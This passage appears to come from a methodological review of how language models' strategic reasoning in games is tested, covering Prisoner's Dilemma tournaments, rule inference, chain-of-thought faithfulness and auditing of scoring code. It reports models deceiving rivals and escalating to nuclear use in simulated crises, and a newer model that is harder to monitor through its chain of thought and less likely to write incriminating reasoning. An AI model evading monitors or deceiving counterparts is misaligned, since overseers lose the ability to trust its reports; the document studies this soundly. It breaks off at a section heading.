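To detect a stock strategy like this, a tester needs opponents against which the strategy does badly. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If the opponent alternates between cooperating and defecting regardless of what the other player does, tit-for-tat is always one move behind. It scores 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5, while always defecting scores 5 and 1, an average of 3. Against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin, tit-for-tat averages 2.25 and always defecting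 averages 3. A player who wanted points and had noticed that these opponents never respond to its moves would defect every time.

### Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros based their case for strategic reasoning on tournaments with these payoffs. Most of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten stock strategies and two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Every player played every other. The tournaments ran for five phases, and players that scored well per move gained copies in the next phase, while those that scored badly lost them. The prompt gave the chance that the match would end after each round (10%, 25% or 75%).

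When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which almost always defected, grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini, which almost always cooperated, died out. Gemini made the better choice, because even against an opponent that answers one defection by defecting for good, always defecting earns 5 + 1/3, or about 5.3 points per match on average, while always cooperating earns 3 × 4/3 = 4. But three matches in four ended after a single round, so the models had almost no history to learn from, and Gemini needed only to respond to the chance given in the prompt.

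Payne and Alloui-Cros give three arguments that the models reason and don't just memorise. One is based on the models' written explanations, which need separate checks. Another is that random moves, unpredictable endings and unfamiliar opponents produce far too many situations to memorise. This rules out a stored list of moves but not a stored rule such as tit-for-tat, which covers all those situations.

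The remaining evidence is that the models play in distinct styles. The table shows how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round, in the tournament where matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round. The last two rows show two standard strategies. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match.

| Player | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only this player defected | Both defected |
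|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **Grim trigger** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A player using grim trigger with occasional lapses would produce figures much like Gemini's. But these figures are averages over all opponents, so a player that adapted to each opponent could produce them too. To distinguish between these two kinds of player, we would need Gemini's choices against each opponent separately, especially the alternating and random ones.

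Payne and Alloui-Cros report results for single opponents, but the scores are hard to interpret. One opponent, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and changes it otherwise. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 37.65 points per match against it and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 29.34. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute the improvement to greater cooperation. But a player can earn at most 3 points a round against this strategy, plus 2 extra points once per match, and matches should average about 9.6 rounds. That allows about 31 points, so the newer model's 20 matches must have been unusually long. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each main tournament only once.

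Other evidence suggests that training can give models habits of this kind. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in either case (2.1% and 1.0%). Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which fits no known strategy. Models from the same company often played in a similar style. These results fit learned habits at least as well as they fit different ways of reasoning. The figures for the frontier models are rough, because Affonso ran only one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

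Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger because they almost never cooperate straight after a defection, but tit-for-tat never does so either. A tester should measure what the models do once the opponent has gone back to cooperating, because that is when the two strategies differ. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten-round games and never in round ten. This is a response to the stated length of the game, which a model can make without learning anything about its opponent.

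Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments also included a program that does model its opponents. It assigns a probability to each of four strategies (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperating and always defecting), updates them by Bayes' rule after every move, and plays the best response to the most likely one. In the 10% tournament with the newer language models, this program grew from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o mini reached three and Gemini stayed at two. Giving a language model and this program the same histories and comparing their moves round by round would be more informative than comparing these counts.

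### Matching frequencies without finding the rule

A model disposed to cooperate may also learn how to exploit an opponent but not do it, so its play would not show what it has learned. Rock-paper-scissors avoids most of this problem because it is zero-sum.

In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this game to test whether language models can identify a player's rule from a record of its moves. They generated games between two programmed players and gave the models the full record and a list of 19 possible players. Sixteen of these draw each move from fixed probabilities. The other three react to the opponent's last move: one copies it, one plays the move that beats it, and one plays the move that loses to it. The models had to name both players after 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 rounds.

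Wang and colleagues also applied maximum likelihood to the same records. This method picks the rule on the list that makes the observed moves most probable. It identified every player correctly at every length. Reactive players are easy to identify this way. A copier matches its opponent's previous move ten times out of ten, while a player who chooses evenly at random does so with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000.

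The perfect score on the other players is more surprising, because two of them play similarly. One plays rock, paper and scissors 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, and the other 50%, 33% and 17%. If the moves are independent, maximum-likelihood classification should misidentify the second player as the first about one time in nine after 100 rounds. The generated records may have matched the stated frequencies more closely than independent draws would.

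The language models did worse than this method. Each of the seven model configurations identified the history-dependent players less often, on average, than the other players, and the difference was statistically significant for all except GPT-5. Longer records did not improve the models' accuracy and often reduced it. A learner that used the evidence well should improve with more of it, but the models may have lost their place or miscounted in a list of 1,000 rounds even though they understood the rules. GPT-5 also ran at a low reasoning setting, so these results may understate its ability.

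Models often identified the wrong strategy but still came close on a cruder measure, the frequency of each action. Of 282 strategies that models identified wrongly, 41.8% matched the true action frequencies to within 0.02 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the frequencies). This can easily happen with reactive players. A player that copies an opponent who favours rock will also favour rock, so its frequencies look like those of a player with a fixed preference for rock.

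Suppose the copier, which repeats its opponent's last move, has played rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows only these frequencies will always play paper, expecting to win half the rounds and lose a quarter. The copier will then play paper too, and every round after the first will be a draw. An opponent who knows the rule can win every round after the first by playing whatever beats their own last move. A model that reproduces a player's action frequencies, or people's average cooperation rate, may therefore have missed the rule that produced them.

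A model that identifies a player's rule may still fail to apply it. Wang and colleagues gave four models the true record and asked only for the next move. DeepSeek's model was right 93.3% of the time with reasoning on and 52.5% with it off. GPT-5 was right 82.5% of the time and GPT-5 mini 54.2%. A reactive player's rule completely determines its next move, but DeepSeek without reasoning was right only 66.7% of the time, and GPT-5 mini 70.0%, even when they had identified the player correctly.

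### Fitting learning rules to a model's choices

The models in that study only watched, and they had a list of the possible rules. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had models play the games themselves. Mentalization means inferring what others believe and intend, and using this to guide one's choices. In their inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects, and by shirking if not. Each model played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to its choices.

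The researchers then asked which of several rules best predicted each model's choices. One was to work with a fixed probability, without learning. The other three learn in different ways:

- **Reinforcement learning** favours actions that have paid off and does not represent the employer at all.
- **Fictitious play** estimates the probability p that the employer won't inspect and chooses the better action given p. After each round, p moves to p + η(x − p), where x is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.3, one round without an inspection raises p from 0.5 to 0.65.
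- **Influence play** also adjusts p for the effect of the employee's own last action on what the employer will do next.

The table shows average earnings per round and the best-fitting rule. The models chose directly in one condition and first predicted the employer's move in the other. Sohail and colleagues did not test GPT-5 in the second condition because it already reasons before answering.

| Model | Earnings, choice only | Earnings, prediction first | Best-fitting rule, choice only | Best-fitting rule, prediction first |
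|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 14.2 | 22.4 | Fixed probability | Influence play |
| **DeepSeek** | 18.0 | 25.1 | Reinforcement learning | Fictitious play |
| **GPT-4.1** | 18.5 | 27.8 | Reinforcement learning | Influence play |
| **GPT-5** | 26.6 | – | Influence play | – |

People earned about 27, and influence play also fitted their choices best. Sohail and colleagues conclude that asking for a prediction led the models to reason with more sophistication. GPT-4.1's predictions support this, because they were better than chance. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were significantly worse, and both models still earned more than before.

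DeepSeek's earnings seem to have risen because its choices became harder to predict, and there's no sign that it understood the employer better. The formulas and averages in the study imply that the employee earns 50 for the right choice and nothing for the wrong one. If so, an employee who tosses a coin earns 25 on average against any employer. When DeepSeek only chose, it worked in 1.4% of rounds, so the employer could learn to inspect. Predicting first made DeepSeek vary its choices, and its earnings rose to 25.1, almost exactly the average from tossing a coin.

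A good fit to a sophisticated learning rule doesn't show that a model has an accurate belief about its opponent. Influence play fitted Gemini's choices best, even though Gemini predicted the employer worse than chance. The best-fitting rule can also describe a model's choices poorly. When Sohail and colleagues simulated choices from the reinforcement-learning rule fitted to DeepSeek, the simulated employee worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek itself worked in 1.4%. Testers should always run this simulation before describing how a model learns.

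The second game was rock-paper-scissors with neutral letters for the actions. The opponent was a program that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds. GPT-5 outscored people and DeepSeek against all three. Its scores rose as the opponent reasoned more deeply, while theirs fell. Based on beliefs the researchers inferred from the choices, GPT-5 tended to play one level above each opponent. People and DeepSeek did so consistently only against level 0.

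GPT-5's scores are good evidence that it learned something about each opponent, since the programs respond differently to the same history. They are weaker evidence about how it learned, because GPT-5 could have picked up recurring patterns in a program's moves without working out how the program chose them. The inferred beliefs don't show which it did, since players who seemed to adapt correctly more often did not score significantly higher. The comparison with people is uneven because GPT-5 saw the last ten rounds in every prompt, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds.

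### Changing the opponent's rule mid-game

Each language model in that experiment played one opponent per game, so the results don't show whether it would adapt if the opponent's play changed. A tester can find out by switching the opponent's rule partway through a game, without warning. A model that learns from its opponent should do worse for a few rounds and then recover.

Wang and colleagues' three reactive rules suit this test. Suppose the opponent's rule is to copy the model's last move for 30 rounds, then to play the move that beats the model's last move. In each round, the opponent follows its current rule with 90% probability and makes each of the other two moves with 5% probability.

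The tester should run an ideal learner and some simple ones against the same opponent. The ideal learner knows the three rules and how often the opponent departs from them, and it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose it also knows that the rule has a 2% chance of changing after each round. One move that fits the new rule raises the probability of that rule from about 1% to only 16%, because a copier also makes such a move 5% of the time. A second such move in the next round raises it to 78%, so the ideal learner changes its reply in the third round under the new rule.

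| Player | Behaviour after the switch |
|---|---|
| **Ideal learner** | Usually finds the right reply within about three rounds |
| **Learner that counts all past rounds equally** | Expects copying to continue for about 30 more rounds |
| **Learner by trial and error** | Soon drops the old reply, but its first new one is right only half the time |
| **Fixed rule** | Keeps reacting in the same way |

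The speed of recovery and the first new reply both help to distinguish these players. A model may find the right reply to a single switch by luck, so the tester should use many games, with switches at random times and in random order. The model should also get the list of possible rules, or the comparison with the ideal learner will be unfair.

The tester should score predictions and choices separately. Even a perfect predictor would be right only 90% of the time against this opponent. Asking for a prediction can change how a model plays, as Sohail and colleagues found, so the tester should ask in a copy of the conversation and let the original game continue without the question. The tester can then check whether each choice was the best reply to the model's prediction. A model that predicts well but replies badly has learned the opponent's rule and isn't using it. If a model wins despite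 predicting badly, it is probably following a stock strategy that happens to suit the opponent.

Some of the games should be against an opponent that moves at random. Random moves have no pattern to learn, so the spread of scores in these games shows how high a model can score by luck alone.

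## Using the model's written reasoning as evidence

A model's chain of thought gives the tester more to check than its move alone. In Zhang and Sarkar's modified 11–20 game, a request for 58 could be a guess, but that is less likely if the model first lists 70, 68, 66, 64, 62 and 60 as the requests at levels 0 to 5. However, the model produces both the chain of thought and the move by predicting tokens. Its training text includes many worked solutions, so it can reproduce an explanation as easily as an answer.

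People who cite written reasoning as evidence may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| **The text agrees with the action** | Have someone who hasn't seen the action read the model's belief from the text, then check whether the action is a best response to it |
| **Changing the text changes the action** | Alter the belief partway through the text, let the model continue, and compare the actions |
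| **The text describes the computation that produced the action** | Change something in the prompt that affects the action, and check whether the text mentions it |

A model could write a sound argument for defecting even if it would have defected regardless of what it wrote. The text would then agree with the action without influencing it.

### Comparing stated beliefs with actions

Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each chain of thought and copy out the move the player predicted its opponent would make. This judge did not see the player's action or the opponent's level, and it had to quote the passage it relied on. If the player predicted a level-5 move, its chain of thought counted as depth 6. Zhang and Sarkar compared this depth with the one implied by the player's action.

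When the prompt stated the opponent's level, the two depths were almost the same across the range from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often played one level too low, but its stated beliefs were also too low, so its two depths still nearly matched. When the models had only the opponent's past moves, the two depths differed at the two noisier settings. At the clearest setting, they matched except at depths 1 and 10. At depth 10, the models usually identified the opponent correctly, but in the modified 11–20 game they mostly chose the default of 70.

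This gap doesn't show that they ignored their reasoning, since 70 was the better request against such a noisy opponent. More noise makes the gap even harder to interpret. Under the formula that generated the past moves, a level-5 opponent at the middle setting asks for 60 only about a quarter of the time. Asking for 58 then earns about 64 on average, while asking for 70 always earns 70. A model could therefore name the opponent's most likely move, respond sensibly to the noise, and still show a large gap between the two depths.

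A better check compares the action with the best response to everything the model wrote about the opponent, including the likelihood it gave each move. Zhang and Sarkar define a score of this kind, but their comparison across levels uses depths instead. They also excluded trials where they could not determine one of the depths. Confused reasoning is harder to read, so they describe the agreement they found as an upper estimate.

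Even perfect agreement between a model's written reasoning and its choice would be weak evidence of strategic reasoning. If a chain of thought ends with "so I should ask for 58", a model can predict that 58 comes next without understanding the game. The earlier steps are more informative, particularly in a game such as Ring 11–20, where a model can't get them right by continuing a simple pattern.

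### Changing the text to see whether the action changes

Zhang and Sarkar also claim that models perform much better when they write explicitly about what the opponent expects of them. In the trials with past moves, DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the action in the answer key 21.4% of the time when its text contained such a statement and 10.4% when it did not. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 40.3% and 19.3%.

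This is only a correlation, and the models may have written such statements more often in games they were likely to get right anyway. Claude wrote them in 6% of trials, the lowest share of the four models, yet its overall accuracy works out at about 21%, compared with 17–18% for the others. To find out whether the statements help, researchers would have to add or delete them and see what the model does next.

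The simplest intervention is to switch the written reasoning off. When Wang and colleagues did this to DeepSeek's model, it became much worse at predicting a player's next move. Outside games, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that switching it off made little difference when four models judged sources. With or without written reasoning, the models responded to the style of a source's methodology but not to whether its statistics were valid. Any explanation the models wrote for their judgements therefore can't have caused this pattern.

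*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same series on tests of understanding other people's beliefs. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, ToMBench, but worse in every pairing on another, ToMATO. The paired models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning. Still, the results suggest that models can answer some questions about beliefs without writing out their reasoning.

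If accuracy falls when the text is removed, we know that producing text helped, but not that its meaning did. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an experiment that tested whether the meaning matters. They trained models to find paths through mazes, using data in which each solution followed a record of how a standard search algorithm had found it. For some models, they swapped the records between mazes, so each solution followed a different maze's record. Models trained only on swapped records still solved new mazes with high accuracy. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records.

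In a related experiment, Kambhampati and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions using intermediate steps. Training on incorrect steps paired with correct answers gave better results than training on correct steps. The researchers suggest that intermediate tokens may work like a helpful addition to the prompt, raising the chance of a right answer without having to make sense to a reader.

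These experiments show that text can improve a model's answers without describing a valid way to reach them. They don't show that every model ignores the meaning of what it writes. Relying on the content of swapped records would not have helped a model trained on them, whereas a model trained to solve problems by writing out arithmetic may well use the numbers. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that they can't directly check the reasoning of general-purpose models in the same way.

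In a game, the tester can change the content of the model's written reasoning without changing its length. Suppose a model playing the modified 11–20 game writes that its opponent will ask for 60. The tester stops the model there, changes 60 to 66, adjusts the earlier steps to fit, and lets it continue. If the model now asks for 64 instead of 58, its stated belief influences its action. If it still asks for 58, the action probably depends on something else, such as the description of the opponent in the prompt. The tester should also try edits that reword the belief without changing it, since any interruption might affect the action.

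This test requires access to the raw chain of thought, and Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show it. Someone testing those companies' models may see only a summary, which is weak evidence of what influenced the model's action even when it fits that action.

### Checking whether the text leaves out a cause

Researchers often test whether a chain of thought describes the computation behind an answer by planting a misleading hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the chain of thought, the description is incomplete. Zhang and Sarkar cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) among work showing that features of the prompt often affect models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

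*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer of one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in the answer shown to the user. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. The chain of thought therefore mentioned the hint much more often than the answer did, but still omitted it in about one case in eight. Even a chain of thought that mentions the hint could still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

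In the formatting experiment by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.2 cooperated far less when the persona was written in bullet points than when it was written in prose. To apply this test to games, a tester could collect the model's reasoning from both conditions and look for any mention of the format. If the model explains its defections only in terms of payoffs and the opponent, its explanation leaves out something that changed its behaviour.

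An invalid step followed by a correct conclusion also suggests that the model didn't reach its answer through the written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models, in separate conversations, to check their own solutions for illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed an illogical shortcut, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56. The study takes the first result as a sign that the model knew it was making an error, but the second result weakens that evidence.

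### Whether hard reasoning has to pass through the text

Arguably, written reasoning must be informative when a task is hard enough. Before producing each token, a standard language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A tester can look for such tasks by asking the model to answer without written reasoning. If it responds correctly to a level-2 opponent but not a level-8 one, and succeeds against both when it can write out its reasoning, the text probably carries something it needs for the longer calculation.

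Kambhampati and colleagues could reply that the text may carry this information in a form that readers misinterpret. The editing test helps address this objection by checking whether the action follows the meaning a reader would give the words. The argument for using written reasoning as evidence is weakest in the small games that testers use most, because comparing two payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma takes so few steps that a model can do it before writing anything.

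*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends reasoning models differently, arguing that imitating people's step-by-step reasoning can produce new information and so counts as reasoning in its own right. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Kambhampati and colleagues' main objection. They ask whether the written steps lead logically to the answer, and leave aside whether the process resembles human reasoning.

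The written reasoning of newer models may also be less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability across most output lengths.

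These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra misdescribes its reasoning in ordinary games. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning, which fits the argument about hard tasks. But a model with more control over its chain of thought is better able to write the reasoning that a tester seems to want, and faithfulness results from older models may not apply to it.

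The argument also depends on how a model is built. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped architecture, which can pass input through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more calculation between tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque.

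### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who ran the Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments with Alloui-Cros, has made an ambitious attempt to learn about models' strategy from their written reasoning. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns (760,000 according to Payne's 2026 blog post, *Shall we play a game?*). Payne says in the post that he wanted to learn why the models acted as they did, as well as what they did.

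In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next action. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Payne concludes that the models reason about their rivals' beliefs, deceive them and reflect on their own abilities, all without explicit instruction.

However, the prompts asked for much of this reasoning. They told each model to assess how well its rival predicted its moves, how credible the rival was and how well it understood its own thinking. One country's leader also had a profile describing him as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. When Gemini played this leader and wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, it may have been elaborating on the profile. Payne notes that the models' styles persisted whichever country they played, which suggests that the profiles don't explain everything.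 Giving both leaders the same neutral profile would show how much the profiles influenced the models' reasoning.

Some of the written reasoning closely matches the actions. In one game, Claude wrote that its rival probably expected restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this, and then escalated. Payne infers that Claude's broader strategy was to build trust when little was at stake and exploit it later. He points out that Claude did what it had announced in 84% of low-level actions, but went further than announced in 70% of mid-level and 60% of high-level ones.

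Part of that pattern comes from sorting the turns by the action taken. Suppose a player picks its announcement and its action independently, each equally likely to be low, medium or high. Two thirds of its high actions will exceed the announcement and none of its low ones will, even if it has no plan to deceive. Sorting the turns by what Claude announced would be more informative, as would looking for a plan in its reasoning from the early turns, when it was supposedly building trust.

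In other cases, models' actions didn't match their written reasoning. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often wrote that its position was getting worse but continued to show restraint, and it lost all four of these games against other models. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models often wrote that a question might be unsolvable but rarely declined to answer it. Payne suggests that training from human feedback made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate, though he says he can't prove this from outside the company. If he is right, GPT-5.2's stated strategic reasons left out the main cause of its restraint.

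Payne argues that the reasoning probably informed the decisions, because the models wrote their assessments and predictions first and then received them word for word when choosing. This order makes influence possible but doesn't show that it occurred. He also asked for a private rationale and a statement reconciling the action with the prediction, and lists both after the action. If the models wrote them in that order, neither could have affected the choice. The staged design would make an editing test easy, even without access to the raw chain of thought. An experimenter could replace a prediction of restraint with one of a nuclear strike before the decision stage and see whether the action changes.

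In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), League and Dawson challenge the idea that we know why models escalate. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. In League and Dawson's wargame, the models avoided war even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after that side had an explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

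League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives cause escalation, while others attribute it to training data full of writing about coercion and deterrence. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say their results can't show which explanation is right. Their game also let players describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's had them choose from a menu.

Payne's rules give some support to the explanation based on game design. The side that escalates further generally gains territory, and enough territory wins the game, so escalation may often have been a good response to the incentives. Reading more of the models' reasoning is unlikely to show whether they were responding to those incentives or imitating Cold War strategists, because a model could write about credibility and resolve in either case. An experimenter could instead run the same crisis with and without a stated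 objective, with a menu and with free choice, and with rules under which escalation loses territory. If the models kept escalating after seeing that it lost them territory, the incentives in Payne's rules could not be the whole explanation.

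## Checking that the scores record the model's own choices

In every test so far, a program reads the model's answer, records a move and calculates a score. If it records a move that the model never made, the score reflects the program's behaviour instead of the model's. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found that this had happened in their own study of 1,855 games among seven models. They checked the first release against the raw transcripts and withdrew most of its main claims.

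### Empty answers recorded as moves

Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. GPT-5 mini did the same in some games. The program recorded a fixed move in place of the missing answers and gave no warning.

| Game | Move recorded for an unusable answer | Share of Kimi K2's moves | How Kimi K2 appeared |
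|---|---|---|---|
| **Bluffing game** | The lowest possible claim | 99.5% | It never bluffed |
| **Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma** | Defect | 78% | It exploited cooperative opponents |
| **Auction** | Half of its private value | 88.8% | It bid perfectly |

The other models mostly cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so Kimi K2's recorded defections let it beat all of them. Its cooperation rate seemed to fall from 77% to 5% during the game, and the first release described this as strategic timing.

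The auction is a worse case, because the substituted bid was the equilibrium move. Each player has a private value v between 0 and 100, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. If the opponent bids half of their value, a bid of b wins with probability b/50 and earns (v − b) × b/50 on average. This is highest at b = v/2, which was the substituted bid, so a model that returned nothing appeared to bid optimally. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had used the auction as a control for general strategic skill, and withdrew the conclusions they had based on it.

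The substitute moves also distorted the results of models that had answered properly. The first release reported that models that were better at judging what a partner knew were worse at the bluffing game, with a correlation of −0.95. Only four models had enough valid answers in both games, and their original ratings gave a correlation of −0.98. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun recalculated the ratings from valid games alone, the correlation was −0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to 0.85. Removing the silent models from the comparison had not corrected the other models' ratings, which still included easy wins against the silent models.

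### The wrong target for bluffing

In the bluffing game, each player receives a private value from 1 to 6, claims that value or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points and a tie earns 1. If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the challenged claim is honest, the challenger loses 2 and the other player gains 2.

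The target in the first release was based on different payoffs, under which players also earned the value they claimed. This target was a bluffing rate of 0.340 for players with values of 1 to 3, and the release reported that the models had converged to within 4% of it.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun later solved the game that their program actually ran. In the equilibrium they found, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. We can check the claim of 6 by hand. It comes from an honest player with probability 1/6 and from a bluffer with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, so a third of these claims are bluffs. Challenging one earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average, and the opponent has no reason to prefer challenging or accepting.

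Players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff in this equilibrium and players with a 3 never do, so the bluffing rate for values of 1 to 3 is 2/3. The rate across all six values is 1/3, which happens to be close to the old target. The recorded rate for values of 1 to 3 was 0.344 in the last two rounds, also close to the old target, but only because none of the substitute moves were bluffs. Among valid answers, the rate was 0.515. Pechon-Elkins and Chun don't claim that the equilibrium is unique, so 2/3 may not be the only defensible target.

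### A missing value reported as zero

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had two models play the bluffing game against copies of themselves under three descriptions: a narrative, a formal account of the rules and a bare list of payoffs. The first release reported that neither model ever bluffed under the formal or bare description. But the analysis program read its data from a log of past rounds, and the reworded versions had left that log empty, so the program reported a bluff rate of zero instead of missing data.

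In the raw records, moving from the narrative description to the other two made almost no difference to how often Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed and increased GPT-4o mini's bluffing about eightfold, although rewording had seemed to stop both models from bluffing. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time under the narrative and formal descriptions and 58% under the bare one. GPT-4o mini bluffed 8% of the time under the narrative, 67% under the formal description and 65% under the bare one. We can't tell which change in wording caused the increase, because only the narrative used the word "bluff" and only the other two showed the range of legal claims again each round.

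### Quantal response equilibrium

The first release presented quantal response equilibrium as a measure of strategic sophistication. In this theory, players make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones, and each player responds to how the others actually play, mistakes included. The probability of an action with expected payoff U is proportional to exp(λ × U), the same formula used for Zhang and Sarkar's noisy opponents. If λ is zero, players choose at random, and as λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. λ can be fitted to a model's choices, but the fitted value is not necessarily a measure of the model's rationality.

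However, λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If one of two actions earns 2 points more than the other and a model chooses it 73% of the time, the fitted λ is 0.5, because e/(1 + e) is about 0.73. If we multiply every payoff by 100 and the model's choices don't change, the fitted λ drops to 0.005. Something close to this happened in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, where Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 37% and 45% of the time while the payoffs grew 100,000-fold. Its fitted λ would have to shrink by a similar factor to match those choices.

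Sampling temperature also changes λ. A language model gives each possible token a score z, and the software chooses tokens with probability proportional to exp(z/t), where t is the temperature. If the scores are κ times the expected payoffs, this is the quantal response formula with λ = κ/t, and only κ is a property of the model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the same correspondence and has to assume that κ is constant across prompts.

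Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, asked GPT-4o mini to infer which of two boxes a coloured ball had come from. The same model's fitted λ was effectively infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. If λ were inversely proportional to temperature (κ/t), it would have halved to about 6.6 when the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1, so the model's scores were probably not strictly proportional to the payoffs.

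A higher temperature can make a model's choices look closer to equilibrium. Foster found that it pushed choices towards an even split, which was the equilibrium for one player in his game but usually not for the other.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o mini cooperated 99.5% of the time, yet Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated its λ at zero, the value for random play. Their fit assumed payoffs that mostly favoured defection, and it did not allow λ to go below zero.

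### Predicting new choices from a model's own bluff rate

A fitted theory should predict choices it was not fitted to. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted each candidate theory to 70% of the games and used it to predict the bluffs in the rest, repeating this for five random splits. Their simplest candidate was a single bluff rate for each model, which ignores the payoffs, the opponent and the player's private value. The table covers the five models with usable answers. Its last three columns, converted from the published scores, show the geometric mean of the probabilities each candidate gave to the model's actual choices, which would be 50% for a coin toss.

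| Model | Bluff rate | Model's own fitted rate | Equilibrium rate of 2/3 | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 73% | 53.8% | 54.1% | 50.0% |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 63% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 50.1% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 71% | 54.4% | 54.3% | 50.7% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 29% | 54.6% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 11% | 69.6% | 36.1% | 50.0% |

Each model's own bluffing rate predicted its choices at least as well as every equilibrium candidate, since the small differences in favour of 2/3 for Claude and DeepSeek are within the noise. The equilibrium rate was a good predictor only for models that happened to bluff about that often. Predictions based on the equilibrium strategy for each private value were far worse. Claude bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, whereas the equilibrium player always bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and never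 with a 3.

These results are evidence against equilibrium play, but they don't show that the models ignored their situation. Claude's bluffing varied with its value, which a single rate can't capture. The quantal response candidate was also at a disadvantage because its formula still used the incorrect payoffs from the first release. Still, anyone who fits such a theory should compare it with a constant rate. Jia and colleagues fitted a version of quantal response equilibrium to the models they tested, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun suggest that without this comparison, differences in simple propensities can be mistaken for differences in strategic reasoning.

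### When the answer format fails

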